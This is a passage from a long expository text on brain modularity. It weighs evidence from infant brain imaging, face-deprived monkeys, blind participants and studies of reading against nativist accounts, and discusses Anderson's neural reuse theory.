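The case for intact grammar in Williams syndrome also looks weak. People with the condition have better vocabulary than grammar, and they have trouble with some constructions, such as embedded relative clauses. Fluent speech in a person with an IQ of 51 is not good evidence of grammar without intelligence, because, as Karmiloff-Smith pointed out, that person might have a non-verbal mental age of seven, and most children have acquired most of their language by five. Adults' language is also a poor guide to infants' language. Adults with Williams syndrome have better language than adults with Down syndrome, but when Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and their colleagues tested infants with the two conditions in 1999, they found no difference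 in language.

A narrow deficit can also have a broad cause. Karmiloff-Smith described a Costa Rican family in which about half the members began to go deaf around age ten and were completely deaf by 30. Geneticists traced the deafness to a mutation in a single gene, which affects the tiny fibres that keep cells rigid throughout the body. Most cells still work with the mutation, but the hair cells of the inner ear are especially sensitive to a loss of rigidity, so those affected lost only their hearing. A mild general fault in the developing brain might similarly harm one ability far more than the rest.

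So a selective deficit in a child is poor evidence for an innate module. But Williams syndrome does not show that typical children *learn* to see faces as wholes. A nativist could argue that people with the syndrome may lack an innate face module and make up for it by recognizing faces the way other people recognize objects. They would get plenty of practice, because infants with the syndrome spend far more time than others looking at faces. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know what the typical brain does before it has much experience.

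### The nativist case from young infants

Karmiloff-Smith's summary was published in a journal in 1994, along with commentaries. The commentators whom Thomas and Johnson discuss mostly urged her to move further from Fodor. Timothy Johnston wanted to drop the word "innate", which he thought was used in place of an explanation of how genes affect the brain. Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski argued that neurobiology had already made innate modules implausible.

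Nativists can make a stronger reply with a test that Karmiloff-Smith herself proposed. She wrote that if Fodor was right, brain imaging should show specific circuits responding to specific kinds of input from the beginning. She expected infants' brains to respond in a less differentiated way. Thomas and Johnson think the results have broadly proved her right, but several newer studies make this less clear.

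Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, requires people to lie still, and awake infants rarely do. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports usable scans from nine of the 17 infants tested, who were three to eight months old. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more to faces than to scenes, or the reverse, arranged much as they are in adults. This difference is weak evidence that a region is specialized for faces, because the region may respond more to faces than to landscapes only because faces are compact and rounded.

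Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) made a stricter comparison in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combining data from 65 infants who watched videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Only 33 lay still long enough to be included in the analysis of particular regions. In adults, the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds much more to faces than to anything else. Even in infants aged two to five months, it responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. So did two regions that in adults also respond to other kinds of social information. A fourth region, which in adults processes the parts of a face, was not yet selective for faces in the youngest infants.

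Scalp recordings suggest a later start. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* found responses to faces in infants older than four months, but not in 17 infants aged three to four months. The two results may be compatible, since scalp electrodes could easily miss a small region on the underside of the brain.

In the largest of these studies, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (February 2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues obtained usable scans from 101 infants at about two months, scanned 44 infants at nine months, and compared both groups with 17 adults. The participants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. For each pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the resulting patterns of brain activity were. If two cats produce more similar patterns than a cat and a tree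 do, the activity carries information about categories.

In the ventral visual cortex, the patterns carried such information at two months, even after the researchers had allowed for colour, size and two aspects of shape. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things, and this distinction became much sharper with age, its correlation with the brain data rising from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A region on the side of the brain that helps adults recognize objects showed no reliable pattern at two months. The visual system therefore does not seem to mature strictly from simple features to complex ones. In The Transmitter's article *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, Apurva Ratan Murty, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, said that researchers should reconsider the usual bottom-up picture.

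These results fit nativism better than most neuroconstructivists would have expected in the 1990s. But a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things. O'Doherty and colleagues found that the infants' brain activity patterns resembled those in an artificial network trained on images more than those in an untrained one, so features of this kind can be learned. They leave open whether the infants had learned them, and note that two-month-olds would have to do so with blurry vision and poor colour vision.

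A brain region can also carry information about a category without containing a specialist for it. The same stretch of cortex distinguished all 12 categories, and nothing in the study suggests that any part of it specialized in cats. The researchers deliberately left out faces, for which the brain probably does have a specialist. The nativist case therefore depends more on the results of Kosakowski and colleagues, but the infants they studied had all been looking at faces since birth.

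### Faces by touch

Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, scanned 15 people who were born blind while they handled 3D-printed models of faces, hands, chairs and mazes. A part of the fusiform gyrus, in the same place as the face area of sighted people, responded more to the faces than to the other models. The response was about as strong as in sighted people handling the same models. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained congenitally blind adults to recognize faces using a device that turns images into sound, and also found a preference for faces in the fusiform gyrus.

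Ratan Murty and colleagues used their data to test several explanations of why this region always forms in the same place. One is that people look straight at faces, so the part of the cortex that receives input from the centre of the retina comes to specialise in them. But people born blind never receive that input. Another is that the region starts out with a preference for curved shapes, but in blind participants it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes.

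The region's connections with the rest of the brain were a better guide to where it responds to faces. The researchers measured how its activity rose and fell with activity elsewhere, and trained a computer model to predict the location of each person's face-selective response from those measurements. A model trained on sighted people made accurate predictions for blind people, and vice versa. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior author, told MIT News in *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* that the brain seems to have constraints at birth, in the form of connections to higher-level regions. She added that visual input probably plays a role in people who can see.

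This is probably the best piece of evidence for the nativist side, but it shows only that people can develop a face-selective region without *seeing* faces. The blind participants had their own faces and had presumably touched other people's. They had also spent decades with people whose voices, moods and identities mattered to them. To find out whether a face region needs any experience of faces, researchers would have to keep a young animal from seeing faces and scan its brain.

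### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, studied three macaques raised with almost no exposure to faces. Laboratory staff reared the monkeys by hand and wore welders' masks whenever they were with them. The staff played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and fur-covered surrogate mothers. The monkeys could hear and smell other macaques but not see them. The only faces they saw were in some pictures shown during tests, which began when they were three months old.

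Macaques normally have several small regions, known as face patches, that respond more to faces than to objects. All the control monkeys had them by the age of 200 days. In the three monkeys that had not seen faces, face-selective responses were weak, variable or absent, and they did not appear in the same places from one scan to the next. The rest of these monkeys' visual cortex looked normal, with regions for bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. They had seen plenty of hands, and their hand regions were larger than those of the controls.

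When shown pictures containing both faces and hands, the control monkeys looked longer at the faces, well before their face patches appeared, while the face-deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that interest in faces is learned. They propose that the visual system starts with a map of the retina, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. An infant learns to look straight at whatever matters in its surroundings. If it looks straight at faces, the neurons that receive input from the centre of the retina will be active whenever a face is present, and active connections survive competition with less active ones. A face patch then forms in that part of the map without any innate template of a face. This is close to Karmiloff-Smith's account of modularization, with the retinal map and early looking habits as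 the biases.

A nativist can reply that the monkeys were born with a face region, which withered because they never used it. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found face-selective regions at birth or a genetic marker for them, and that a predisposition which disappears without experience is hard to tell apart from learning. This last point seems to dismiss the distinction too quickly. When a kitten's eyes first open, it already has cortical neurons that respond to each eye, so it does not have to learn to have them. Yet if one eye is kept closed during the first months, few neurons still respond to that eye. The deprivation experiment shows that a face region needs experience either to form or to survive, but it does not show which.

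Evidence from younger or differently raised monkeys favours some innate interest in faces. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any faces for 6 to 24 months and reported that they still preferred pictures of faces and could tell individual faces apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they became good at telling apart faces of that species and had trouble with the other. Arcaro and colleagues object that neither the preference nor the ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant in the deprived animals, although both were in the controls.

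But their own monkeys saw no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, by which time an early preference could have faded. *Face processing in animal models*, a review of research on newborn animals, describes macaques raised without faces that seemed to have a coarse representation of them at three weeks. If so, macaques may start with a rough preference for anything face-like, the kind of "kickstart" Karmiloff-Smith had in mind. This preference would lead them to look at faces and so develop face patches.

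It is harder to explain why the blind people had a face region and the monkeys did not. Touching faces may not be enough, since the monkeys could have touched their own at any time. Perhaps a face has to provide information about somebody, as faces and voices do for blind people living among others but a welder's mask does not. The difference in species may also matter, as may age, since the people were adults and the monkeys were mostly scanned in their first year.

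An experiment with an artificial network suggests another route. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify pictures after removing every image that contained a face from the training set. The network still developed units that responded selectively to faces, though less selectively than usual, and it could still tell faces apart. Features learned from other things must have been enough, so a face-selective response in a brain that has never seen a face need not come from an innate template. But the deprived monkeys had also seen many other things, and in their case this was not enough.

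### What is there at birth

The connections that Kanwisher mentioned can be studied directly in newborns, who have seen very little. Kubota, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex*, traced the long-distance nerve fibres of 42 sleeping infants, from newborns to six-month-olds, and of 21 adults. They located the areas that in adults respond most to faces, bodies, places or words, and mapped each area's connections to the rest of the brain. From these connections alone, a computer program correctly predicted the category an area responds to most in adults in 83% of cases, and its type of cortex, as defined by the arrangement of its cells, in 97%. The predictions were about as accurate for newborns as for adults.

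The future face and word regions had more connections to the part of the early visual cortex that represents the centre of the visual field, and the future place region had more connections to the part that represents the edges. These connections may explain how the retinal map can matter even though the face region forms in the usual place in blind people. The fibres from the centre of the map are there at birth whether or not light ever reaches the eye.

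Different areas of the cortex also behave differently from the start. *Development of visual cortex in human neonates* reports scans of 73 babies taken within a day of birth. Activity in each area of the ventral cortex already matched activity in its counterpart in the other hemisphere more closely than activity in neighbouring areas. Karmiloff-Smith's view that the newborn neocortex is much the same everywhere therefore looks wrong, at least with regard to its connections.

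Having these connections at birth doesn't mean that newborns have the specialists themselves. Kubota and colleagues could predict where word regions would be in newborns, but nobody thinks that newborns have a specialist for printed words. A region of the cortex can have the right connections for a job long before it does the job, which is what Karmiloff-Smith meant by domain relevance. Between infancy and adulthood, these regions also lose some of their connections to the parietal cortex and gain connections to the lateral prefrontal cortex, where workspace neurons are especially dense.

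For faces, infants probably start with a fairly detailed plan of connections and perhaps a rough preference for face-like things. The connections would explain why the face region forms in nearly the same place in everyone. Current evidence suggests that the region's selectivity for faces depends at least partly on experience, though experience might maintain a weak innate selectivity rather than create it. Face recognition is one of Dehaene's standard examples of a workspace specialist, and it is a much better candidate for an innate one than most. But even for face recognition, "innately specified" seems to describe the specialist's location better than its function.

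## Reading as a specialist acquired by learning

Reading is clearly learned, whereas it is an open question whether face recognition is innate. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain* that writing is about 5,000 years old and that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Yet literate adults have a small region in the left visual cortex, close to the face area, that responds strongly to print.

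Dehaene, the neurologist Laurent Cohen and several colleagues named this region the visual word form area in 2000. Dehaene, who also co-developed the neuronal workspace theory, has spent much of his career studying a specialist that people acquire only through learning.

### Neuronal recycling

If evolution did not supply cortex for reading, learning must use cortex that evolved for something else. Dehaene and Cohen (2011), in *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading*, call this neuronal recycling. They argue that by school age, genes and early experience have organized a child's brain quite tightly, which leaves limited room for change. Learning to read therefore takes over a piece of cortex whose existing tuning and connections nearly suit the task.

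This region of cortex processes fine detail at the centre of vision, which people use to read letters. It also responds to places where lines meet, in shapes like T, L and Y. These junctions help people recognize objects, since a T often marks a place where one surface hides another. The region is close to areas that process spoken language and probably has strong connections to them.

Dehaene and Cohen think that the cortex has influenced writing too, because scripts changed over the centuries until their characters were easy for this part of the brain to learn. They cite a survey which found that the world's scripts all use the same set of line junctions, with roughly the frequencies found in natural scenes. This gives their view some support, although people may also have favoured such shapes because they are easy to draw.

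Some of what the region does in a reader can only come from learning, whatever it did before. It treats "RAGE" and "rage" as the same word, although "G" and "g" look different. It responds more strongly to meaningless strings of letters when their letter pairs are common in the reader's language. It also distinguishes words, but not pictures, from their mirror images, which readers need to do to tell "b" from "d".

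### Adults who learned to read late

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) used fMRI to scan 63 Brazilian and Portuguese adults. Ten could not read, 22 had not gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. In one task, which did not require reading, they watched for a picture of a star while letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards appeared.

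The better people read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to letter strings. If people who could not read responded equally strongly in a slightly different place, group averages would hide it, so the researchers found the spot near the usual location that responded most to writing in each person. Reading performance accounted for 46.5% of the variation in how strongly these spots responded to letter strings.

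The groups differed in more than literacy, since people who miss school also tend to be poorer. The difference remained, though, when the researchers compared the illiterate adults with 11 literate adults of similar social and economic status. It also appeared among the people who had never gone to school, so the region can develop without schooling or an early start. But the late learners read only moderately well, and the study does not show whether more practice would have given them the same brain responses as people who learned in childhood.

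If reading takes over cortex from older functions, those functions might suffer. The visual word form area responded less to faces in the literate adults than in the illiterate adults of similar status, but the loss was small. The spots that responded most to faces responded just as strongly in good readers, and only the cortex some distance from them responded less. The reduction was clearest in people who had learned to read as children.

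### Children before and after they learn to read

In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) followed individual children instead of comparing groups. They scanned ten French six-year-olds six times, from the summer before school to the end of the first school year, and scanned eight of them again a year later. None of the children could read more than seven words a minute at the start, but they averaged 33 by the end of the first year. In the scanner, the children looked for the cartoon character Waldo among pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies.

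In the first two scans, no part of the visual cortex responded specifically to words. The word region appeared two to four months after school started, already in its adult location. By the end of the study it was clear in eight of the ten children. One of the other two was the second-worst reader in the group.

The researchers then checked how the same cortex had responded before the children could read. It had responded weakly to tools and hardly at all to faces, and it still responded to tools after the children learned to read. By contrast, the areas that responded most to faces or houses at the end of the study had already done so in the first scan.

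Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues revised the recycling hypothesis accordingly. They now propose that reading takes over cortex that has no strong specialization yet, rather than displacing an established specialist, and that reading also keeps face responses from spreading into that cortex as the child grows. This could explain why the region responds more to faces in illiterate than in literate adults, although it barely responds to them in six-year-olds.

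Ten children is a small sample, and they were getting older as well as learning to read. But Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues cite research on children of about six who had taught themselves to read before school. These children already had the region, while others of the same age did not, so age alone is not enough to produce it.

Parts of the parietal and frontal cortex also responded to words in the first months of school, but this activity then declined. The researchers associate the parietal activity with the slow, letter-by-letter reading of beginners. The pattern resembles the Stroop simulation, in which workspace neurons became less active as the task became routine.

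### Connections that exist before reading

Kubota, Yan and colleagues found that a newborn's nerve fibres already predict roughly where the word region will be. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) studied activity instead of fibres, measuring how closely it rose and fell together in different brain regions at rest. They compared 40 newborns, scanned within a week of birth, with 40 adults.

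In both newborns and adults, activity in the language areas matched activity in the word region (in newborns, its future site) more closely than it matched activity in the neighbouring face and scene regions. The language areas taken together were also more closely linked to the word region than to object regions in adults but not in newborns, so the connections probably become more specific with age.

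The researchers had to use maps from other people because they couldn't yet locate the newborns' own word regions. But Li and colleagues describe an earlier study that scanned the same children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. Each child's connections at five predicted where that child's word region would be at eight, even though that cortex did not yet respond selectively to letters at five.

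Newborns already have the right connections for reading, and Ghuman and colleagues suggest that these evolved for other ways of linking sight with language. People match a speaker's mouth movements to sounds, much as readers match letters to sounds. They also name objects, much as readers recognize a word like "yacht", whose spelling is a poor guide to its pronunciation. However, researchers have hardly tested whether the visual word form area helps with lip-reading.

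### Losing the ability to read

In the 1890s, the French neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described a patient who could no longer read words normally but could still write. Neurologists call this condition pure alexia. In mild cases, people can still read letter by letter. According to Dehaene and Cohen, some patients with severe cases cannot name a single letter but easily recognize faces, objects and even Arabic numerals.

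Strokes that cause pure alexia tend to overlap at the visual word form area, but they usually damage the surrounding cortex too. Dehaene and Cohen describe a more precise case, in which surgeons removed a tiny piece of cortex near the area from a patient who had had a brain scan beforehand. Afterwards, the patient took more time to read longer words, a sign of letter-by-letter reading. That part of the brain no longer responded to words but still responded to other kinds of pictures.

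Surgeons can also disrupt the region for a few seconds by stimulating it electrically. Ghuman and colleagues review several such studies, in which patients had trouble reading during the stimulation but could still name objects and faces. Stimulation further forward on the underside of the brain disrupted both reading and naming. This is good evidence that the region is necessary for fluent reading, not just active during it.

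*Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia* (2025) reports that this region is often small or missing in children with dyslexia, based on scans of 90 children, 65 of them with dyslexia. Unusual cortex might make reading difficult, but children who find reading difficult also read less, which could keep the region small.

### Whether the region specializes in reading

The psychologists Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin deny that the visual word form area is specialized for written words. It also responds to pictures of objects, and they argue that its neurons are "not specifically tuned to orthographic inputs" (spelling). On their account, the region analyses many kinds of visual shapes, and it responds to words in particular because it interacts with regions that contain information about sounds and meanings.

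Dehaene and Cohen agree that the region responds to things other than words, as they would expect if reading uses recycled cortex. They reply that fMRI measures the combined activity of many neurons, so groups of neurons with different functions can look like a single general-purpose group. Line drawings also tend to contain more line junctions than words. When researchers matched words and drawings for visual complexity, the region responded more strongly to the words.

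This difference seems to depend on skill. Kubota, Joo and colleagues found in *Word selectivity in high-level visual cortex and reading skill* (2018) that only skilled readers had a region that responded more to words than to objects. We would expect this if learning gradually creates the specialization.

The stimulation studies are a more serious problem for Price and Devlin. If the region did the same work for words and objects, disrupting it should make both hard to name. Still, they are right that this piece of cortex is not used only for reading. The reading specialist may be a group of neurons scattered among others, or a pattern of activity across neurons that also serve other functions. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart at the resolution of their scans.

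### Why the region is in nearly the same place in everyone

A nativist can point out that readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese all use much the same area of cortex. If experience alone determined where reading developed, its location should vary a lot.

However, the location varies more than averages suggest. *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability* (Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) found that the region is stable in each person across tasks, but that its size and exact place differ substantially between people. In a map of 19 people's responses to written characters, reproduced by Ghuman and colleagues, no single spot was selective for characters in more than about half of the people. If a child loses the usual site to brain damage, the matching region in the right hemisphere can take over.

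Even so, there must be some innate constraint, because the results from newborns are hard to explain without one and the recycling hypothesis relies on one. But, as with faces, it affects where the region develops more than what the region does. A person who never saw writing would still have been born with the same connections, but would not develop a region that treats "RAGE" and "rage" as the same word.

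Researchers now disagree mainly about which constraint matters most. The visual word form area is active when blind people read Braille and when sighted people read a learned artificial script made of pictures of houses. Ghuman and colleagues conclude that the region's connections matter more than its tuning to particular shapes, because Braille and pictures of houses look very little alike. These findings weaken Dehaene and Cohen's argument about line junctions, but not their claim that reading takes over existing cortex.

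Experience may alter the connections as well. According to *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill in the First Months of Schooling* (2026), five- and six-year-olds who have begun to read show stronger links between the emerging word region and other areas than children who have not. Learning to read may strengthen these links, or children with stronger initial links may learn sooner.

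### Reading and Fodor's nine features

The table compares a fluent reader's recognition of printed words with Fodor's list.

| Feature | Does word recognition have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Yes | It deals with print, although the cortex it uses also responds to other things. |
| Mandatory operation | Yes | In the Stroop test, people cannot help reading the colour word, even though it makes naming the ink harder. |
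| Limited central accessibility | Yes | Readers are aware of the word, but not of how the brain uses the frequency of letter pairs to recognize it. |
| Fast processing | Yes | The region's response to words peaks after about 225 milliseconds, according to Ghuman and colleagues. |
| Informational encapsulation | In part | Spoken language can activate the region, but perhaps not early enough to affect its first response to print. |
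| Shallow outputs | Yes | The region identifies a string of letters, and other areas supply most of the meaning. |
| Fixed neural architecture | In part | The region is in a similar place in most readers, but it is not used only for reading. |
| Characteristic breakdown patterns | Yes | Pure alexia can remove fluent reading and spare speech, writing and face recognition. |
| Characteristic pace and sequence of development | No | Its development depends on when a person learns to read, which may be in adulthood. |

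The verdict on encapsulation is the most debatable. When Dehaene and colleagues asked people to decide whether something they heard was a real word, the visual word form area became active in those who could read, although there was nothing to read. So information from speech can reach the region. Fodor could reply, as his defenders do about the McGurk effect, that both kinds of input belong to a single encapsulated system.

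Timing may also support his view. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain suggest that the region distinguishes combinations of letters for the first 250 milliseconds, and only later distinguishes whole words with similar spellings. Ghuman and colleagues think other regions may contribute to the later stage. If so, the first stage could be encapsulated, which would fit Seidenberg's claim that skilled readers recognize words without help from the sentence.

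Researchers also disagree about what the region passes on. It may produce abstract letters, without font or size, or it may keep some of the visual detail the reader has learned. *A Matter of Font* (2026) found that the region's response to brand names depended more on whether they were in their usual font than on whether they were in capitals, which favours the second view. Either output would be shallow in Fodor's sense, since neither includes the word's meaning.

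Word recognition has six of Fodor's nine features of a module and two more in part. The only one it clearly lacks is the one that stands for innateness. It is therefore probably a module on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Fodor, though someone who treats strict encapsulation as essential could disagree.

A specialist can therefore have a definite place in the brain and operate automatically even if its function is not innately specified. However, one small region is not large-scale specialization, which Fodor thought experience could hardly produce.

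## Neural reuse and the problem of shared parts

Reading uses cortex that evolved for something else, and most other abilities may do the same. In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that circuits established for one purpose commonly come to serve others, often without losing the first. He thinks evolution tends to work this way because reusing an existing circuit is often easier than building a new one.

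For example, people trying to remember a phone number often repeat the digits silently. This uses parts of the brain that also produce and process speech. These parts presumably did not evolve for temporary storage, but they do it reasonably well. People remember fewer items when the items are long words or sound alike, or when they have to talk in the meantime.

Anderson distinguishes a circuit's "working", the operation it performs, from its "uses", the abilities that operation contributes to. The working is more or less fixed but can have many uses, as the same kind of spring can drive a clock or snap a mousetrap shut. If abilities share most of their parts, they must differ mainly in how those parts interact. Language and attention, for example, would differ more in which regions are active together than in which regions are active.

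Fodor expected each module to have its own neural circuitry. If Anderson is right, very few abilities do, whether innate or learned.

### Reuse and ordinary plasticity

In Anderson's theory, a circuit can take on a new use while keeping the old one, even when nothing has gone wrong. The circuit itself may hardly change, and may only need to start working with circuits it did not work with before. Anderson accepts that plasticity is a kind of reuse, but discussions of plasticity often concern a circuit that changes function, for example because an injury has cut off its usual input.

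Anderson also thinks each local circuit has biases that limit what it is good for, and he rejects the idea that small patches of cortex can do almost any job. Long connections in the brain take more energy and space than short ones, so if neighbouring patches could learn to do everything language requires, language would probably have stayed in one region.

### Evidence from brain scans

Anderson tested his theory on 1,469 published fMRI experiments from 11 domains: carrying out actions, inhibiting them, watching them, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. In each experiment, researchers had scanned people during a task and a control task, then subtracted the control activity from the task activity. This should remove activity from whatever the tasks have in common, such as seeing words on a screen. Anderson divided the cortex into regions and counted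 the domains in which each region was active.

With 66 large regions, the average region was active in about nine of the 11 domains. A large region could easily contain several specialists, so he repeated the count with 998 small ones. The average fell to 4.3 domains, but of the small regions with any activity, 92% were active in more than one domain. The count therefore depends a good deal on the size of the regions, and even smaller ones might look more selective. But the experiments supplied only about 11 activations per small region, so the count may have missed some uses.

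Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, examined which brain regions work together across 1,127 tasks from ten domains. They treated two regions as partners in a domain if the two were active together more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. They measured the overlap between each pair of domains as twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two domains' item counts. If two domains each used 50 regions and had 30 in common, the overlap would be 60/100, or 0.60.

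| | Average overlap between two domains | Overlap between random networks of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Partnerships | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Domains shared more regions, but fewer partnerships between regions, than chance would predict, as Anderson's theory implies. Both overlaps would be low if each domain had its own regions, and high if the whole brain took part in everything. Both differences from chance were statistically significant, but neither was large, and random networks would already share half their regions.

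Anderson also predicted that abilities that evolved later would use more scattered regions. The later an ability evolves, the more existing circuits it can draw on, and there is little reason for the useful ones to be next to each other. Language was the most scattered of eight domains, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. Many differences between neighbours on this list were not significant, but language was significantly more scattered than each of the last three. Emotion fits the prediction less well, since it is presumably very old but came fourth.

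He similarly predicted that older regions should have more uses because they have been available for longer. Researchers don't agree on which regions are older, so he assumed that age increases from the front of the brain to the back, which he admitted was an oversimplification. Regions further back did have more uses, but position explained only 10% to 17% of the variation. The direction is still interesting because the visual areas at the back of the brain are supposed to be among the most specialized.

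### Broca's area

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and part of it is now known as Broca's area. Anderson points out that this area is also active when people prepare a movement, put actions in order, recognize or imitate other people's actions, or listen to music. Perhaps the area helped to control actions before language evolved, and language then used it too. Music may have come later and drawn on features that the area had acquired for language.

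However, many such findings are averages over groups of people. Brains differ in shape, so researchers fit each one to a standard template before averaging. The exact location of the language areas still varies from person to person, so a point on the template may fall inside one person's language area and just outside another's. If the neighbouring tissue responds to arithmetic, the point will appear to respond to both language and arithmetic.

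Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, avoided this problem by analysing 40 people individually. The participants read sentences and lists of made-up words, and after each they said whether a particular word had appeared in it. Tissue that processes language should respond more to the sentences, while tissue that responds to mental effort in general should respond more to the made-up words, which are harder to remember. Between 13 and 16 of the participants also did easy and hard versions of each of six other tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations or digits, and the Stroop test.

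At least 90% of the participants had both kinds of tissue inside Broca's area. General-purpose tissue surrounded the language tissue. The general-purpose tissue typically responded more to the harder version of a task, whatever its content, while most of the other tasks had little effect on the language tissue. But in the rear part of Broca's area, the language tissue also responded more to the harder versions of the Stroop test and of remembering digits. *The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, likewise attributes some apparent differences in selectivity to individual variation and to the general-purpose areas close to the language areas.

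This is a serious problem for Anderson, because blurring could produce the same pattern as reuse. Suppose that a language specialist in Broca's area cooperates with the temporal lobe, and that a general-purpose neighbour cooperates with the parietal lobe. An analysis that treats the two as one region will find that it has many uses, with different partners for each. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, found a similar pattern in published data. Subdivisions of Broca's area were active together with a left frontotemporal network for language alone, and with frontal and parietal regions for functions that language shares with other domains. The result fits reuse, but it also fits two neighbours that each have their own partners. Anderson's count of small regions is open to the same doubt, since he assigned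 each activation to the nearest region, whose centre could be up to 13 millimetres away.

Anderson also describes experiments in which researchers used stimulation to disrupt the left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe. This impaired people's awareness of their fingers as well as their handling of numbers. The region therefore seems necessary for both, although stimulation can affect two neighbouring circuits at once. His behavioural evidence includes an experiment in which people were slower to judge a sentence such as "close the drawer" if they had to answer by moving their hand in the opposite direction to the action described. Richard Morey and many colleagues, including the original experimenters, later repeated this in several laboratories and did not find the effect.

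Reuse still occurs on any of these accounts, because the general-purpose tissue that Fedorenko and colleagues found has many uses in each individual. But their results suggest that some regions are much more specialized than Anderson's averages imply.

### Modules made of shared parts

Carruthers, who argued that the whole mind consists of modules, welcomed Anderson's theory. He compared the mind to a hi-fi system, in which one can replace the speakers without replacing the tape deck. He thought modules would share parts wherever they could do so without losing too much efficiency.

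Anderson replied that Carruthers could not have both shared parts and modules that evolution could modify separately. Carruthers needed such modules, but sharing parts makes separate changes difficult. A hi-fi's components may share an amplifier, but Anderson thinks the brain is more like a boom box, in which the radio and the tape player share knobs and chips. Changing a chip to improve the radio may also change how the tape player works.

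Carruthers also argued that a complex system is unlikely to evolve unless its parts can change independently. Anderson replied that this argument applies better to how a complex system first arises than to how it later acquires new abilities. For new abilities, evolution only has to search through many existing circuits for a few that happen to work well together, and it is good at searching, even though a human designer might struggle to imagine a new use for a given circuit.

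Brain damage can remove one ability and spare another, as in pure alexia, which may seem strange if abilities share so many parts. Anderson replies that such clean deficits are the exception. Even famous patients often have several problems, but one is more obvious than the rest. Damage to an artificial network without modules can also produce a selective deficit. Selective deficits are therefore weaker evidence for separate parts, but they remain hard to explain if two abilities depend on exactly the same parts in the same way.

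In his 2014 book *After Phrenology*, Anderson relied less on fixed workings. He described a region by its profile across many kinds of task, and an ability as the product of a coalition of regions that forms for a task and then breaks up. Even within a region, chemical signals can change which neurons act together, so the same tissue may behave like different circuits at different times. A temporary coalition could do a specialist's work while it lasted, but it could not keep working in the background if other coalitions needed its members.

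The philosopher John Zerilli thinks that modules are compatible with the evidence for reuse only if they are very small. His best candidates are cortical columns, narrow groups of neurons that the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle described in the 1950s. A "brain module" of this size might handle one aspect of detecting edges or judging depth, but not vision or language as a whole. Zerilli is not sure that even columns count as modules, because the surrounding network may affect a column so strongly that it has no speciality of its own.

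In workspace theory, such brain modules would only be parts of specialists, so we could accept that modules exist at this scale without knowing whether the specialists themselves can work independently.

### How much cortex can change

Some neuroscientists go further than Anderson and hold that cortex can take on an entirely new function, at least after an injury or early in life. Makin and Krakauer (2023) deny this in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They accept that an injury can change which inputs an area responds to most, but they say an area has reorganized only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and affects behaviour as a result.

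One of their examples comes from mice, which have a small patch of sensory cortex, called a barrel, for each whisker. Even before researchers destroyed one barrel, cells in the neighbouring barrels responded to its whisker. These cells appeared to take over the whisker after the damage, but their responses became stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on the remaining one. No additional cells began to respond to it.

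Experiments on newborn ferrets are a harder case for Makin and Krakauer. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to a relay station that normally supplies the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed a map of line orientations, much like the one in visual cortex. The ferrets could use this pathway to detect light, and lost that ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a signal is a generic computation that several sensory areas can perform. The experiment did not show that the ferrets could use the new map to tell orientations apart.

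This standard seems rather demanding. An orientation map in auditory cortex is a considerable change, and Makin and Krakauer accept that unusual input can affect how cortex develops. They are more persuasive about adults, in whom many apparent takeovers may come from existing connections strengthening.

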